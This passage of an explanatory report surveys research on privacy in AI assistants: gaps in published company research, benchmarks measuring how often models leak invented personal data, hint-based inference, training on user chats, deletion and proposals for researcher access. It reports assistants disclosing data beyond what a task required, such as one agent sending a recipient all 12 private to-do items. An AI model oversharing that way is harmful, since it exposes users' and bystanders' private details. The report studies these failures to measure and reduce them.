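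Neither count includes research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had earlier surveyed 80 safety papers from three companies, noted that companies may have good reasons to withhold some research, such as keeping security details from attackers. Companies may therefore know much more about their products than these counts suggest, but outsiders can't check that knowledge or build on it.

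### Recent tests of what assistants share

Research on assistants has grown since Mireshghallah and Li's count. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe active but scattered work on databases, document search, stored memories, access control and hidden instructions. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), which cites the count, tests whether an assistant combines results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion that no single result contained. *CIMemories* gives models profiles with more than 100 facts about an invented user and checks which facts they reveal in different tasks. The highest rate of inappropriate disclosure was 69%.

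*Capable but Careless* tested whether 15 models could share what a task required and nothing more. Each of its 117 scenarios had a request, a recipient and invented personal data spread across apps such as a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. The researchers listed in advance which items the reply had to include and which it had to leave out. A reply that included even one item it had to leave out counted as a leak.

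On average, the models leaked in 67.9% of scenarios and included everything necessary in 68.8%. Twelve of the 15 models leaked in more than half of the scenarios.

| Model | Included everything needed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
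| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0% | 93.2% | 0.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what was needed and the worst at leaving out the rest. GPT-5.4's leak rate was low partly because it refused to act in some scenarios. The last column adjusts for refusals by dividing the leak rate by the share of scenarios the model didn't refuse, which for GPT-5.4 gives 18.8 / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4%.

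In most of the tests, the models read the data as text and wrote a single reply. The researchers also had two of the models operate the apps on screen. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and message Nora, who wanted a status update. The model sent her all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner.

An automated search created the scenarios by altering everyday requests, and it favoured those in which other models had finished the task but disclosed too much. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an assistant would leak in ordinary use. The researchers recommend using the results to compare models, so the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative than the average.

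A simple instruction to consider the recipient before writing cut average leakage in three models' attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of complete replies from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter that removed sensitive details from finished replies also reduced leaks, but it lowered the share of complete replies to 22.5% because it had no information about what the task required. *PrivacyBench* (2025) likewise reports that a privacy instruction reduced average leakage to 5.12% in longer conversations with five models.

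Some instructions can make leaks more likely. LeadDev describes a study of workplace assistants in which asking for a thorough answer led to more violations. Directing the assistant to relevant documents nearly doubled the violation rate, and the assistant also conveyed less of the essential information.

A model that follows a privacy instruction can still reveal a secret through hints. *InferPriv* tested newer models on 950 routine cases, such as booking a hotel for a user with diabetes. A reply that asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast never mentions diabetes, but the recipient could easily guess it. A second model played the recipient. It read only the incoming request and the reply, then made three guesses about the user.

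When given a privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact, but in 25.2% of cases at least one of its five replies allowed the recipient to guess it. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 16.2%. These figures exclude correct guesses that the recipient would have made without the sensitive data. The assistant could often have met the user's need more discreetly, for example by asking whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medicine.

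These experiments tested models with invented data, not Siri AI or Gemini as they run on a phone. A finished product has its own data selection system, instructions and confirmation screens, any of which could change the result. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent through all its data sources under a single privacy policy. A phone assistant would need that kind of test because one request can draw on messages, photos, memories and a web search.

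### Safety tuning, recovery, harm and deletion

No company appears to have published how many of its users' chats go into safety tuning, or what share of the tuning data they make up. Published research instead describes what company policies allow. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic had just announced. Only Microsoft described removing specific details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Readers can't tell from a policy that permits training on every chat whether the company uses a thousand of them or a billion.

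*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about its training data and how people use its models.

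There is more evidence on whether someone could recover users' data from a model, but most of it comes from laboratory models. Mireshghallah and Li cite research suggesting that fine-tuning typically raises memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%. Pappu and colleagues measured much lower rates for ordinary code, so the rate depends on the data and the method. Measuring memorization in a commercial assistant would usually require the company's help.

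Research on harm mostly counts exposed records. Mireshghallah and Li list several chatbot incidents. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, became searchable online after users pressed a share button. An unprotected database at the Chinese company DeepSeek exposed over a million lines of logs, including chat histories. These numbers don't show who lost money, a job or a friend as a result. The benchmarks have a similar limit. *Capable but Careless* counts a reply as one leak whether it reveals a vet's appointment or a colleague's illness. Harm to bystanders is even harder to study because researchers would have to find people who may not know that an assistant processed their data.

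Researchers have done a good deal of work on unlearning, but it addresses only the deletion of data from the model, not from the other copies a product keeps. Mireshghallah and Li reported that in 2025 Google's deletion process could take up to two months, and encrypted backups could last for six months. They also found that users of ChatGPT and Claude might have to manually delete data imported from other services, in several places. Such rules describe what should happen, and checking whether companies follow them requires access to their storage. Some of the clearest evidence that deletion can fail comes from the US government's complaint against Amazon, not from a research paper.

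### Why the gaps persist

The most obvious cause of gaps in published research is outsiders' limited access to data. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies hold the full chat logs, incident reports, tuning data and internal test results. Outsiders rely mainly on press reports and on limited or outdated collections of chats. Anthropic has built a tool called Clio to study Claude conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that it covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not those who use Claude through other businesses' products.

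Companies also have reasons to keep what they find secret. A detailed log might prove that an assistant leaked private data, which could help a plaintiff or a competitor. Strauss and colleagues call this secrecy economically rational. They also say that concern about catastrophic risks from AI leads companies to study the model itself and neglect the product around it. Their count can't establish motives, however, since a company might also work on alignment because it makes a chatbot more useful.

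Mireshghallah and Li say their two largest categories dominate because research communities are already established around techniques such as differential privacy and encryption. Academic researchers also have an incentive to work on these techniques, which offer well-defined problems that a student can study with public data and an open model. Measuring what Siri AI puts into a prompt, by contrast, would probably require Apple's help.

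Studying private chats also reduces privacy, because it lets another stranger read real conversations, and the bystanders mentioned in them probably never agreed to take part. Good privacy protection, however, can leave researchers with nothing to study, as with Apple's private servers and Gemini Nano. Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that a lack of visibility into how people use AI can make other kinds of privacy incident more likely.

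### Proposals for outside access

Strauss and colleagues propose a system modelled on the reporting of financial trades. Companies with high-risk products would provide event logs protected by differential privacy, records of the steps a system took, and descriptions of each model's version, training methods and known limits. Verified academics would receive limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

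The proposal also includes legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for companies that share data and researchers who investigate it. Strauss and colleagues compare this to US banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from being sued for doing so in good faith.

They argue that the cost would be small because companies already use standard software to record what their systems do, but they don't report a trial or a cost estimate. These records can contain the user's emails, so someone would also have to remove personal details or supervise the researchers closely. Differential privacy would work well for measuring common events, such as how often a phone sends requests to a server. It would be of little use for investigating one serious leak, because it is designed to hide individual records.

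Companies could publish some useful figures without showing outsiders any chats, such as how many chats their classifiers flagged, how many a person read and how many went into training. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, argues that companies hosting their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Voluntary reporting has been uneven, however. Partnership on AI rates progress between 2025 and 2026 on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest.

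Disclosure laws may not produce these figures either. King and colleagues expected California's Training Data Transparency Act, due to take effect in 2026, to have limited impact because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

Logs shared by companies would omit anything an on-device assistant never sends them. If manufacturers gave researchers records of what the assistant opened, sent and kept, researchers could instead run tests with invented data, like Chung and Badhe's. Such tests could show whether an assistant shares too much and whether deletion works on the phone, but not how often real users are harmed or how many of their chats are used for safety tuning.
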